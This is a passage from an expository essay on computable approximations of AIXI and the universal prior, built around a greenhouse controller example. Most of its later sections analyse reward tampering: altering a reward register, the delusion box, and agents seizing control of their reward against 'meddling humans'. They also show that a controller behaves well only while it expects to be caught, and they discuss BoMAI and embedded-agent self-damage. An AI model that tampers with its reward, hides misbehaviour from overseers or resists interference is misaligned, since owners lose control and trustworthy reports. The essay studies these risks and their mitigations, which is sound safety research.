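| S_Fast, approximately | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁵⁰ |

The error bound weakens only slightly for sequences that a program can print quickly. If a 1,000-bit program needs n² steps to print n bits, its weight under S_Kt is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/n², so the total log loss of S_Kt is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a year of greenhouse data, this bound is 1,055 bits, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random data whose true probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the data's length. The extra loss of S_Kt over a predictor that knows the true distribution may grow with n, but slowly. If that predictor makes no errors, the number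 of errors S_Kt makes is at most proportional to log n.

Filan and colleagues could prove the logarithmic bound for S_Fast only for sequences without randomness, because a program that prints a noisy log has to contain the noise, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. In the earlier copying example, S_Fast reduces the weight of the 14-bit program from 2⁻¹⁴ to 2⁻²⁸ before any penalty for running time. They suspect that the bound is false for random data. If so, S_Fast would be a poor choice for a greenhouse full of noisy sensors.

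A speed prior excludes less physics than one might expect. The molecular simulation above takes about 5 × 10⁴⁸ steps to cover a year, for which S_Kt adds a penalty of 162 bits. A good program could predict well enough to offset this penalty within hours of data. The penalty is much larger for quantum mechanics, because the best general methods for simulating it exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For 10²⁸ particles, the penalty is on the order of 10²⁸ bits, far more than a program could offset by predicting any record.

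Treating slow programs leniently means having to run them, which takes a lot of computation. Filan and colleagues show that a program can calculate S_Fast to any chosen accuracy in time exponential in the length of the record, and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. Neither can be done in polynomial time, and the proof again uses a sequence in which every bit is the less likely one. On sequences that are themselves easy to compute, polynomial time is enough for S_Fast, but the best method they found for S_Kt still takes exponential time. In 1989 Volodya Vovk described a predictor that does run in polynomial time, but its user must choose in advance how much time and how many bits of program to allow. It has no guarantee beyond those limits, which is also the main weakness of a simple cap.

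### Searching for proofs about policies

Capping the programs in the mixture isn't enough for choosing actions, because the search must also compare possible futures. With two buttons, three possible payments and ten presses to go, it must evaluate 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) sequences. Hutter points out that an agent that plans this way is sure to do well only against others that also plan by brute force. Such agents play chess very poorly if they have to move at a reasonable speed.

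His alternative, AIXItl, applies the limits to policies. Each candidate policy is a program that returns an action and a claim about its own expected future reward.

1. Choose a maximum program length l, a time limit t per action, and a maximum proof length.
2. Generate every string of the maximum proof length, and keep those that prove that some program never overstates its expected reward under the full universal mixture.
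3. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
4. At each step, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. If a program doesn't answer in time, set its claim to zero.
5. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim, and repeat from step 4 after the next observation.

Some claims about an uncomputable mixture can be proved. When rewards are nonnegative, a policy's value can be approximated from below, so a program can add up the contributions it has found so far and claim no more than their sum. A proof can also show that a slow environment program behaves like a faster one, so nobody has to run the slow one. The definition of a good policy therefore still includes detailed physics, but a policy benefits from this only if it can justify its claim within the time limit.

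AIXItl's claimed value is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof of its claim. This guarantee doesn't limit prediction error. It also excludes good policies without such a proof, including some whose claims are true but unprovable. Another difficulty is that a different program may take control at each step. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, with a strategy already in progress.

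Choosing each action takes about t · 2^l computation steps. For l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If every program may use a billion steps, one action takes 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps, and a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 trillion years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word in ordinary text encoding, which is too short for almost any useful controller. The initial search for proofs normally takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter expected a direct implementation to work at best for toy environments.

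### Neth's dilemma

Replacing the exact prior with a computable one also affects the defence of choosing the reference machine arbitrarily. That defence relied on any two universal priors eventually making the same forecasts, which they do because neither gives zero probability to anything the other allows. Defenders of the prior answer the objection that it can't be computed by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both the convergence reply and the approximation reply.

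The argument starts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 result that any computable probability distribution over endless sequences gives probability zero to some computable sequence, namely the one that always continues with the less likely bit. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have since proved something stronger. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

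Time limits can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose a program takes 900 steps per bit on machine U, the fastest equivalent on machine V takes 1,100, and both mixtures exclude programs that take more than 1,000. If the data come from this program, the mixture for U soon predicts them almost perfectly. The mixture for V contains no equivalent program, and if nothing better than the coin-tosser fits, it keeps giving each bit a probability of 1/2 forever. Two approximations of the same universal prior can also disagree in this way, so agreeing on the machine wouldn't prevent it.

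One reply is to allow only approximations that can converge with one another. There is a natural way to do this for S_Kt. If each machine can imitate the other using an interpreter of c bits, running at most s times more slowly, the log losses of the two priors on any record differ by at most c + log₂ s bits. For two ordinary programming languages, both c and s should be small compared with a long record. Neth answers that any such restriction rules out some computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. This is a good objection to calling the result universal. It has less force against a designer who needs a model of one greenhouse for one year and is willing to assume that the greenhouse doesn't produce one of the excluded sequences.

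Another reply is to use the approximations to estimate a prior that remains uncomputable. Neth doubts that a physical agent could really hold such a prior, since anything the agent does must follow from some computation. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to hold it, because the exact prior serves as a definition, like B(n). Different approximations are then better or worse estimates of the same numbers. If two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, and more computation or a mathematical argument might show which. However, no estimate comes with a margin of error, so the designer has no assurance of finding out.

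### Levin search

Even with a finite definition, an ordinary computer needs a way to find the best candidate. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. Given a function g and a target x, the task is to find a y for which g(y) = x.

1. Run all programs in parallel, giving each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. By Kraft's inequality, the fractions add up to at most 1.
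2. Whenever a program produces an answer y, calculate g(y).
3. Stop at the first y for which g(y) = x.

If some program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, solves the problem and checks its answer in T steps, Levin search takes at most 2^ℓ(p) · T steps. If T is a million, the limit is about 10¹⁸ steps for a 40-bit program and about 10³⁶ for a 100-bit program. The factor 2^ℓ(p) doesn't depend on problem size, so for large enough problems Levin search is faster than any method whose running time grows faster than p's. A simpler variant ignores program length and gives the first program every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on.

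Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that many tasks don't have the required form, including learning from rewards. In the greenhouse example, there is no quick test for whether a proposed controller is the best one, and even calculating its score under a capped mixture means running up to 2^l programs. Levin's method extends to optimisation within a time limit, but the search must then repeat this calculation for every candidate it considers.

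### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's method uses proofs about programs instead of checking answers. It starts from a precise specification of a function, such as a slow program p*, and divides the computer's time among three processes.

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and looks for a program that provably computes the same function as p* and has a provable limit on its running time. It adds each such program to a list.
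- Process B also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets 80%. It runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then the best program at that point for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

The total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

for every program p that provably computes the function within a provable time limit t_p(x). The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because its runs double in length, it may spend four times as long as the time limit of the program that finishes, and it has only 80% of the computer, so 4/0.8 = 5.

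The constant d_p is 40 · 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t_p)), where ℓ(t_p) is the length of the program that calculates the time limit. The constant c_p is at least on the order of 40 · 2^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, this is nearly 10³⁰³ steps. Hutter calls these constants tremendous. He gives the example of multiplying matrices with n rows, which one known method does in about n^2.81 steps. If a method that takes about n² log n steps exists, along with the necessary proofs, his algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 for large enough n, even though nobody has found that method.

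That kind of guarantee suits someone who will solve ever larger cases of the same problem. The greenhouse's owner has one record and one horizon and wants one policy, so there are no larger cases over which to spread c_p. The fastest program for a single fixed task just prints the answer, so what matters is the length of the shortest proof that a certain policy is the best. There may be no such proof if the mixture has no caps. If it has caps, a proof exists because one can write out the whole brute-force calculation, but it may be astronomically long.

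### Programs that people have run

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Unlike AIXI, their agent doesn't use the universal mixture or search every possible future. They reported encouraging results in a variety of random environments in which the agent couldn't observe everything.

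It replaces the universal mixture with an extension of *context tree weighting*. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, looking further back in some cases than in others. The method mixes the predictions of every tree up to a chosen depth D and gives simpler trees more weight. For D = 10 there are about 10¹⁸¹ trees, but they share so many parts that updating the whole mixture takes only about D operations per bit. The mixture still dominates every tree it contains, so the error bound still holds for each of them.

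The greenhouse produces 320 bits a minute, so a tree of depth 100 has a window too short to include even the previous minute. It can't represent mould that builds up over weeks, or a boiler replaced last year, unless the current readings reveal them. A depth limit therefore excludes even very simple rules that depend on the distant past, whereas a time cap admits any rule that is quick to compute.

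*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces the complete search through futures. The agent samples a limited number of futures by drawing observations at random from its model, and samples more for the actions that have done best so far. A thousand samples may be enough to choose a button where a complete calculation would need 60 million sequences. But a rare disaster won't affect the choice if it doesn't appear in any of the samples.

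Filan and colleagues mention Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* as a practical descendant of Levin search. Hutter reports that others had applied Levin search itself successfully, despite its enormous factor, when they used it carefully.

### Training on random programs, and learning to search faster

An engineer can also approximate the prior with a neural network by generating random programs, running each for a limited time, and training the network to predict the next bit of their outputs. The time-capped prior has the lowest possible average log loss on such data, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce its forecasts. Most of the computation happens during training, and each prediction afterwards takes little. However, any particular 50-bit program appears only about once in 10¹⁵ samples. Training on 10¹² samples covers programs of up to about 40 bits, and the network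 may not generalise to longer ones.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend Levin's bound from programs to random processes such as agents built on large language models, which reason by producing text step by step. They treat learning as a way to shorten the search. If experience supplies reusable parts, an agent can describe the right solver in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the limit on the search time. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If the data supply 60 of the 100 bits, the limit of 10³⁶ steps in the earlier example drops to 10¹⁸.

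They also prove that this logarithm can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data. A universal solver would therefore learn nothing from data drawn from the universal prior, since that prior has a very short description and the solver's search already reflects it. Training on random programs can still help a network with random initial parameters, because such a network is not yet a universal solver. But the result suggests that after this training, further progress on greenhouses would have to come from data about greenhouses and similar systems.

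The theory is for tasks whose answers can be checked or scored quickly and reliably, such as code that can be run against tests. Experience with similar buildings could help an agent propose good greenhouse controllers much sooner, but the agent would still have to score them. If it scores them with a faster approximation of the defined model, the search will favour controllers whose scores the approximation overestimates.

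## When the reward is not the thing wanted

Even an exact search, with no approximation errors to exploit, can return a controller that earns high rewards while the plants die. This happens when the record does not determine what the reward was measuring.

### Two models of one reward

Suppose a camera estimates each evening what share of the greenhouse's plants is healthy. A program writes the result, a number between 0 and 1, into a register (a small storage cell in a computer), and the log copies the day's reward from there. The controller runs on the same computer and could write to the register itself, but so far nobody has tampered with it. Two programs then fit the record equally well. They simulate the same plants and the same computer, and differ only in what they return as the reward:

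- D returns the share of healthy plants.
- P returns the number in the register.

The letters stand for "distal" and "proximal", meaning farther from and nearer to the agent's own computation. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, explains the terms in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose P is 3 bits longer than D, so D has weight 8/9 and P has weight 1/9. One hundred rounds remain. A round of proper work earns 0.8 under both programs. A round spent writing a 1 into the register earns 1 under P and, we assume, 0 under D.

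| Policy | Total under D | Total under P | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Always alter the register | 0 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Alter it once, then do whatever pays best | 79.2 | 100 | 81.5 |

Although D is eight times as likely as P, the best policy is to alter the register once as a test. The test loses 0.8 in reward if D is right, but gains 0.2 in each of the 100 rounds if P is right. This is the value of information from the two-button example, except that here the designer already knows how the test will turn out. The controller receives whatever number the register holds, so it will receive a 1, which eliminates D. It then alters the register in the other 99 rounds as well, and collects a total reward of 100 while the plants go untended.

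More generally, if work earns w per round and P is k bits longer than D, the test is worthwhile when the number of remaining rounds is greater than

2^k · w/(1 − w).

In the example, the threshold is 8 × 4 = 32 rounds, and each additional bit doubles it. A controller that acts once a minute for a year has 525,600 rounds, enough to justify the test even if P is 17 bits longer. The owner can make the test less attractive by giving almost the maximum reward for good work. With w = 0.99, the threshold rises to 792 rounds, but the reward for excellent work can then be only slightly higher than the reward for good work.

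Other programs similar to P might define the reward as the number the camera program calculates, or as the number that travels down a particular wire. Holding a photograph of healthy plants in front of the camera raises the reward under all of these programs, so their weights add up. Four of them, each 5 bits longer than D, justify the test as much as a single program that is 3 bits longer.

### The delusion box

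The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave a general model of this kind of behaviour. It divides the environment into an inner environment, which contains the intended task, and a *delusion box* between the inner environment and the agent. One part of each action goes to the inner environment. The other part is a program that the box runs on every observation before passing the result to the agent. At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged.

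An agent that maximises reward will program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least p. Not using it gives at most p · r + (1 − p), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward if it has no box. So the agent will use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values of p.

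For r = 0.8 this threshold is 5/6, far above the 1/9 that was enough in the register example. The results are consistent because Ring and Orseau compare permanent use of the box with never using it. A one-round trial gives up much less reward, so an agent that can make one will start earlier.

Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" because they could not prove all of them. They also consider agents that have no reward signal. One receives its score when its observations match a goal, and it programs the box to display that goal. Another receives its score for predicting its observations correctly, and it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Both have to replace their view of the world, whereas the reward maximiser only has to overwrite one number and can still see everything else.

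Only one of the four agents does not keep using the box. It scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and observations it has written itself teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it would be a poor controller for the greenhouse, because it values only knowledge and might kill half the crop to learn how plants die.

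They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something changes the agent.

### What an objector has to deny

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that this problem remains even if the designer can measure exactly what people want. Their example is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In the agent's experience, the reward has always equalled both the number on the display and the number the camera read. The agent can test which of them determines its reward by putting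 a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The result can refute the theory that reward follows the display, but no observation can refute the theory that reward is the number the agent receives.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) apply the same reasoning to AIXI in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. AIXI's mixture contains a program in which the reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That program is correct, so they expect it to end up with most of the weight. AIXI would then gain enough power to control the key permanently, if it could.

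The agent endangers people by trying to keep its reward high. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. In the interview, Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion.

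| Assumption | Its counterpart in the formal task | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person would | The universal prior includes both D and P | Narrow systems that never form such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | The argmax over policies does this by definition | Agents that judge a plan by its worst case |
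| D is not vastly more plausible than P at the outset | P is only a few bits longer | Chess programs |
| Tests are cheap | A test takes one round of 100 | Short horizons |
| Some course of action would secure control of the reward | The controller can write to the register and keep others out | Controllers with few outputs |
| A far more capable agent beats a weaker one if winning is possible | The search returns the best policy against the owner's countermeasures | Contests the owner has made unwinnable |

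The universal prior and the argmax satisfy the first two assumptions, so anyone who accepts the formal task as stated has to deny one of the other four.

Cohen agrees that the assumption about plausibility fails for chess. The program for "a win earns a reward" is very short. The alternative must include a planet, a computer running the game, and some way for pawn moves to influence that computer, which makes it so much longer that no reasonable horizon justifies testing it. The greenhouse is less safe, because a good model of its log must already represent cameras and computers, so a program needs few extra bits to refer to the register. A wide record makes this worse, because extra sensors reveal more about the equipment that produces the reward, even as they help the model find the real causes of the temperature.

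Limited outputs offer some protection. A controller that can only set vents, heating and water cannot write to the register. It might still fog the camera's lens, which would have the same effect if the camera counts a fogged image as healthy, but the owner would probably notice and clean the lens. The conclusion about human survival needs a far stronger assumption, that the available actions include some way to permanently stop everyone from interfering. So, at least for controllers with few outputs, the argument gives much stronger support for ruined greenhouses than for the end of humanity.

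The interviewers raise another objection, from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", that rewards in training select which behaviours persist, and the resulting system need not pursue reward. Cohen replies on Hear This Idea that an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games well has to treat the score as evidence about what to do. For it to pursue the distal goal anyway, he says, it would need an enormous built-in bias towards D. The objection matters for anyone who approximates the search by training a network, but it does not apply to the exact task, because the score there is by definition the sum of the rewards.

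Cohen thinks that using other reward maximisers to guard the register doesn't help much either. A more capable agent could offer the guards permanent maximum reward in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### Changing the record or the controller's inputs

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and marking the resulting rewards as false. The greenhouse's owner could do something similar by writing a 1 into the register on several bad days, then entering the true share of healthy plants in the log. P would mispredict those days and lose its weight. A program that returns "the number in the log after corrections" would replace it, and this program fits the record as well as D does. Cohen makes this point about a button that cancels false rewards, which the proximal model can accommodate just by including the button.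 He thinks such steps might make the proximal model so complex that the agent ignores it, but regards this as an open question.

The test's formula gives an idea of how much complexity the designer needs. A single proximal program must be at least 5 bits longer than D for 100 rounds, and at least 18 bits longer for a year of decisions at one a minute. A few layers of correction might make it that much longer, if they don't also lengthen D and the remaining variants don't have too much total weight.

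A simpler change is to withhold the rewards from the controller. The search still scores policies by the rewards that D and P predict, but considers only policies that act on the other observations. Since the two programs differ only in the reward, a policy can't use those observations to tell which one is right. Altering the register is then worth 1/9 a round, compared with 0.8 for working, so the best policy works in every round. This holds as long as P has less than 80% of the weight, so P could be almost 2 bits shorter than D. The drawback is that the controller can't learn from rewards during the year. On the two-button machine, for example, it could never find out that R gives a reward of 5.

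The designer could also score each policy by its worst total under any program with substantial weight. Always working then scores 80 and testing scores 79.2. Cohen has designed an agent that deliberately breaks the assumption about rational planning, and Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion as one of several approaches and raise concerns about it. In the example, risk aversion protects the plants only while D has substantial weight. If a fault puts a wrong number into the register and that number stays in the log, D may lose that weight, and the worst case would no longer include it.

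### Scoring the world instead of the reward

Several theorists have proposed doing without a reward signal. In 2011 Daniel Dewey suggested giving the agent a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. The formal task already allows this kind of score.

If the function depends only on observations, though, an agent with a delusion box can show itself whatever observations score highest. A function that also depends on actions can give 0 to every history in which the controller writes to the register. But the designer still has to think of every other way an observation could be false, including the fogged lens.

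Bill Hibbard's proposal is to infer a model of the environment from the history, then calculate utility from the states inside the model. Applied to the mixture, the value of a policy becomes

V(π) = Σ P(ν | record) · E[u(the states of ν when π acts)], summed over every program ν,

where E means the expected value and u might be the total number of healthy plants over the horizon. Altering the register doesn't make a plant healthy under either D or P, so it no longer pays. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this is the natural way to prevent *wireheading*, the usual name for an agent taking control of its own reward. He accepts that it requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

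The greenhouse task needs more than an accurate model, because u must also identify the plants inside each program. Suppose one program stores the number of healthy plants in memory cell 12. A second stores the number of sick plants there, and a third stores only average temperatures and a formula for the camera's reading. All three might predict the log equally well. The instruction "read cell 12" is right for the first program but rewards disease in the second, and the third stores no number of healthy plants. The designer didn't write any of these programs, but needs an instruction that works for every program in the mixture.

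The designer could ask the search to find the instructions. An inspector would count the healthy plants on 200 days, and for each program the search would return the shortest rule that computes those counts from the program's internal state. This brings back the original ambiguity, because a rule that reads the simulated plants and a rule that reads the number in the simulated inspector's notebook both fit the counts. The notebook rule may well be shorter, since a number is easier to find in the program's state than a healthy plant.

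Still, the designer has gained something, because the controller does not receive the inspector's future counts, so there is no reason to test which rule is right. Keeping both rules, weighted by length, is also safer than keeping only the shortest. Suppose the notebook rule is 1 bit shorter. If the search uses it alone, the best policy falsifies the notebook every day. If the search weights both rules, the notebook rule has a weight of 2/3, so falsifying the notebook is worth 0.67 a round, less than the 0.8 that honest work is still worth.

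### BoMAI and the closed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep the reward signal but limit what an agent can gain by pursuing it. They call their design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each session, or *episode*, has a fixed maximum number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

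BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans with it alone. In the register example it would pick D and never run the test, because planning with one model gives it no reason to gather information about the others. If P ever became the most probable model, BoMAI would alter the register in every round. BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor instead of experimenting itself. The probability of this is proportional to how much it expects to learn, capped at 1.

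Cohen and colleagues point out that the physical set-up isn't enough, because BoMAI bases its actions on its model of the room, not on the room itself. One model might return the reward the operator gives, and another the reward stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past rewards. Under the second model, BoMAI could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the memory cell.

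They deal with this by changing the prior. During an episode, a model may use only ℓ cells of memory to calculate its observations and rewards. Between episodes it has unlimited memory, which it can use to compute what happened in the outside world. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for some β between 0 and 1. A model that lets outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to simulate those events before the episode ends, which should take extra cells. With β = 1/2, twenty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

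Cohen and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first is about ability. If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, the probability that BoMAI calls on the mentor tends to zero, and BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually becomes at least about as high as the mentor's.

The safety theorem concerns *benign* models. In a benign model, the reward corresponds to some feature of the real world that the current episode's actions can't influence by way of the outside world. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

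1. From some episode onwards, the model BoMAI uses is almost perfectly accurate about everything that happens under its own policy.
2. By assumption, every model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will probably stop using models that need more memory than the true one.

A model that was accurate but not benign would have to violate the third point, so only benign models remain.

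The proof depends heavily on the memory assumption in the second step, and a single accurate model that was neither benign nor large would break it. In the assumption's favour, simulating a room and a city usually takes more memory than simulating the room alone. However, the most compact accurate model might not divide the world into a room and an outside. The available evidence is slight. Among agents that performed above the median on a public set of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. Cohen and colleagues offer this only to show that the assumption can be tested.

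Critics can also question how impermeable the box is. One contributor to the online exchange *Can you give some intuitions about why the system uses a human* says an example there calls for a closer look at this. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Another weakness is that the safety theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. A more severe penalty makes a safe outcome more likely eventually, but it also penalises the true model, which needs memory for the room. If that takes a million cells, the true model's penalty is a million bits at β = 1/2 and four million at β = 1/16, so simpler and less accurate models could outrank it for much longer. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for safety in the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate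 plans there.

BoMAI's reward can still differ from what the operator wants. A model in which the reward is whatever the operator types counts as benign, so BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

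For the greenhouse, the main drawback is that BoMAI can give advice but can't operate the vents. The owner has to reward a planting plan before seeing any tomatoes. The contributor to the online exchange describes how one might still make progress, using the example of a cancer researcher who asks for a proposal, tests it outside, and returns better able to judge the next one. Each round takes as long as the real experiment, a delay the defined model was supposed to avoid.

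### What the designer can see in advance

Good behaviour during a trial is weak evidence that a controller will keep working. Suppose the owner checks the register and would permanently switch off a controller that altered it. Testing is worth 81.5 if the alteration goes unnoticed and 1/9, the expected reward from the one altered round, if it is noticed. Always working is worth 80, so testing is better only if the chance of going unnoticed is above about 98%. Below that level, the best policy is to work in all 100 rounds, which produces the same log as a controller that places no value on the register. On Hear This Idea, Cohen makes a similar point about weaker agents: if people will switch an agent off for doing anything that looks bad, misbehaving is a poor way to maximise long-term reward.

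The designer can learn more from the search than from the trial. One way is to run the search twice, first over all policies and then over only those that never write to the register. In the example, the best scores are 81.5 and 80. Only writing to the register can account for the difference, so the designer is warned before using either controller in the greenhouse. This method works only for tampering that the designer can rule out by restricting actions. It also needs accurate scores, since a 2% error in the approximation could hide the gap.

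Suppose a power cut once reset the register to 0 while the plants were healthy, and the log contains both the power cut and the false reward. P predicts that reward from the state of the register, but D can predict it only with an exception for power cuts. If the exception takes more than 3 bits, P becomes the more probable program. The designer should therefore check old rewards against independent evidence, such as harvest weights, and correct the false ones before conditioning the prior on the record.

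## When the searching machine is part of the modelled world

A greenhouse controller sets the vents and the heating, but it is also a computer on the wall that needs power and stops working if rain gets in. Its actions can therefore damage the computer that chooses them. An interactive model has no natural way to represent that computer.

### Actions that come from outside

An interactive model receives its actions as inputs, so whatever chooses them lies outside the model. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and never suspects that the game is simulating the player. This picture assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from the world they act on.

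A program can still simulate the whole greenhouse, including the controller's circuits. But it reads each action from the input tape and has to insert it somewhere in the simulated world, so the simulated parts of the computer that would have produced the action no longer affect it. Suppose program E inserts each action on the cable between the computer and the vent motors. Program F inserts it in the computer's memory, and the simulated circuits carry it to the cable. As long as the computer works, E and F make the same predictions. If rain ruins the computer, the motors in E continue to respond to every command, while those in F stop responding.

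Some of a controller's effects don't pass through its actions. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the "Heating Up" game, in which an agent may take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if a thermometer shows that the agent is too hot. The reward depends on how the agent arrives at its action, but an interactive model takes only the action as input. Adding the processor's workload to the inputs would account for heat, but not for effects nobody had thought of.

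### Rain on the controller

Suppose the computer sits under a roof vent that has so far been open only in dry weather. Opening the vent raises the daily reward from 0.80 to 0.81. Rain is due on the first of the 100 remaining days. In reality, if the vent were open that day, the rain would ruin the computer, the plants would die, and the rewards would fall to roughly 0.

The total is 80 under both programs if the vent stays shut, but 81 under E and about 0 under F if it stays open. Opening the vent therefore has the higher expected reward whenever E has more than 80/81 of the weight, which happens if F is at least 7 bits longer than E. If no program in the mixture resembles F, the planner's expected reward includes no loss from ruining its computer. E and F fit the record equally well, so we can't use it to choose between them, and which of them is shorter depends on the hardware and on the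 reference machine.

The usual example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer. In the online dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a critic called Rob B debates the point with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Rob B suggests that an agent that has learned about the grit on its camera lens might smash the camera, expecting a clearer view. He also argues that the agent would never expect death, because a program that reproduces the agent's past observations and then stops will always be longer than some program that reproduces them and continues.

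His second argument seems too strong. A program that represents the log as a file written by the simulated computer needs no special rule for the computer's failure, because the file stops growing when the computer fails. If the end of a program's output means no further reward, such a program gives the planner a good reason to protect the computer. The program may not have much weight, though the record can influence that.

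### What a longer record can teach

Xia replies that people could teach AIXI about its hardware through many small, barely safe modifications, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI observe that its arm slows down. The greenhouse's owner can do something similar by cutting the computer's power at random times. The log should then contain the vents' actual positions as well as the commands the policy prescribes for the minutes while the power was off. The owner can work out those commands afterwards.

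E predicts that the vents will follow a command during a power cut, so it loses all its weight when they don't. Adding the rule "except when the power is off" to E might take 20 more bits. F needs no such rule, so it will outweigh the modified E unless F was already more than 20 bits longer than the original. But the modified E would still predict no harm from rain that ruins the processor and leaves the power on. The owner therefore needs to vary the causes of failure as well as their timing.

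If every recorded failure ends within an hour, programs in which the computer always recovers by itself will also fit the log. The owner has an advantage over AIXI, whose record is a single continuous life. A separate recorder can keep the log while the owner soaks an old controller until it fails, leaves the greenhouse without one for a day, and installs a replacement. The log then includes the complete loss of a controller, which an agent that depends on that controller could never observe and remember.

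Rob B has three objections to Xia's plan, all directed at the version in which a human presses a punishment button when the agent approaches danger:

- The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it may ignore a danger that they would overlook.
- Small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and the agent may jump to find out.
- The agent will notice that the punishments come only when a human's hand is near the button.

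The first and third objections are much weaker against the owner's experiments, because the log records real hardware failing and the vents no longer responding, so nobody has to add a punishment. The second objection still applies, because no record rules out a reward for something that hasn't been tried.

Records of failures also provide little information about upgrades. A program can easily represent a failure, after which commands have no effect. But a faster controller would plan better and choose different actions, and a program can predict those actions accurately only if it can reproduce the controller's reasoning.

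### The planner missing from its own mixture

Suppose the owner of a neighbouring greenhouse also runs an ideal planner, such as AIXI, and both growers sell tomatoes in the same market. The price then depends on what the neighbour's planner does. The universal mixture contains only distributions that a program can at least approximate from below, but no program can compute AIXI's policy. The true world may therefore be missing from the mixture. *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that AIXI wins games by assuming that its hypothesis space includes the world.

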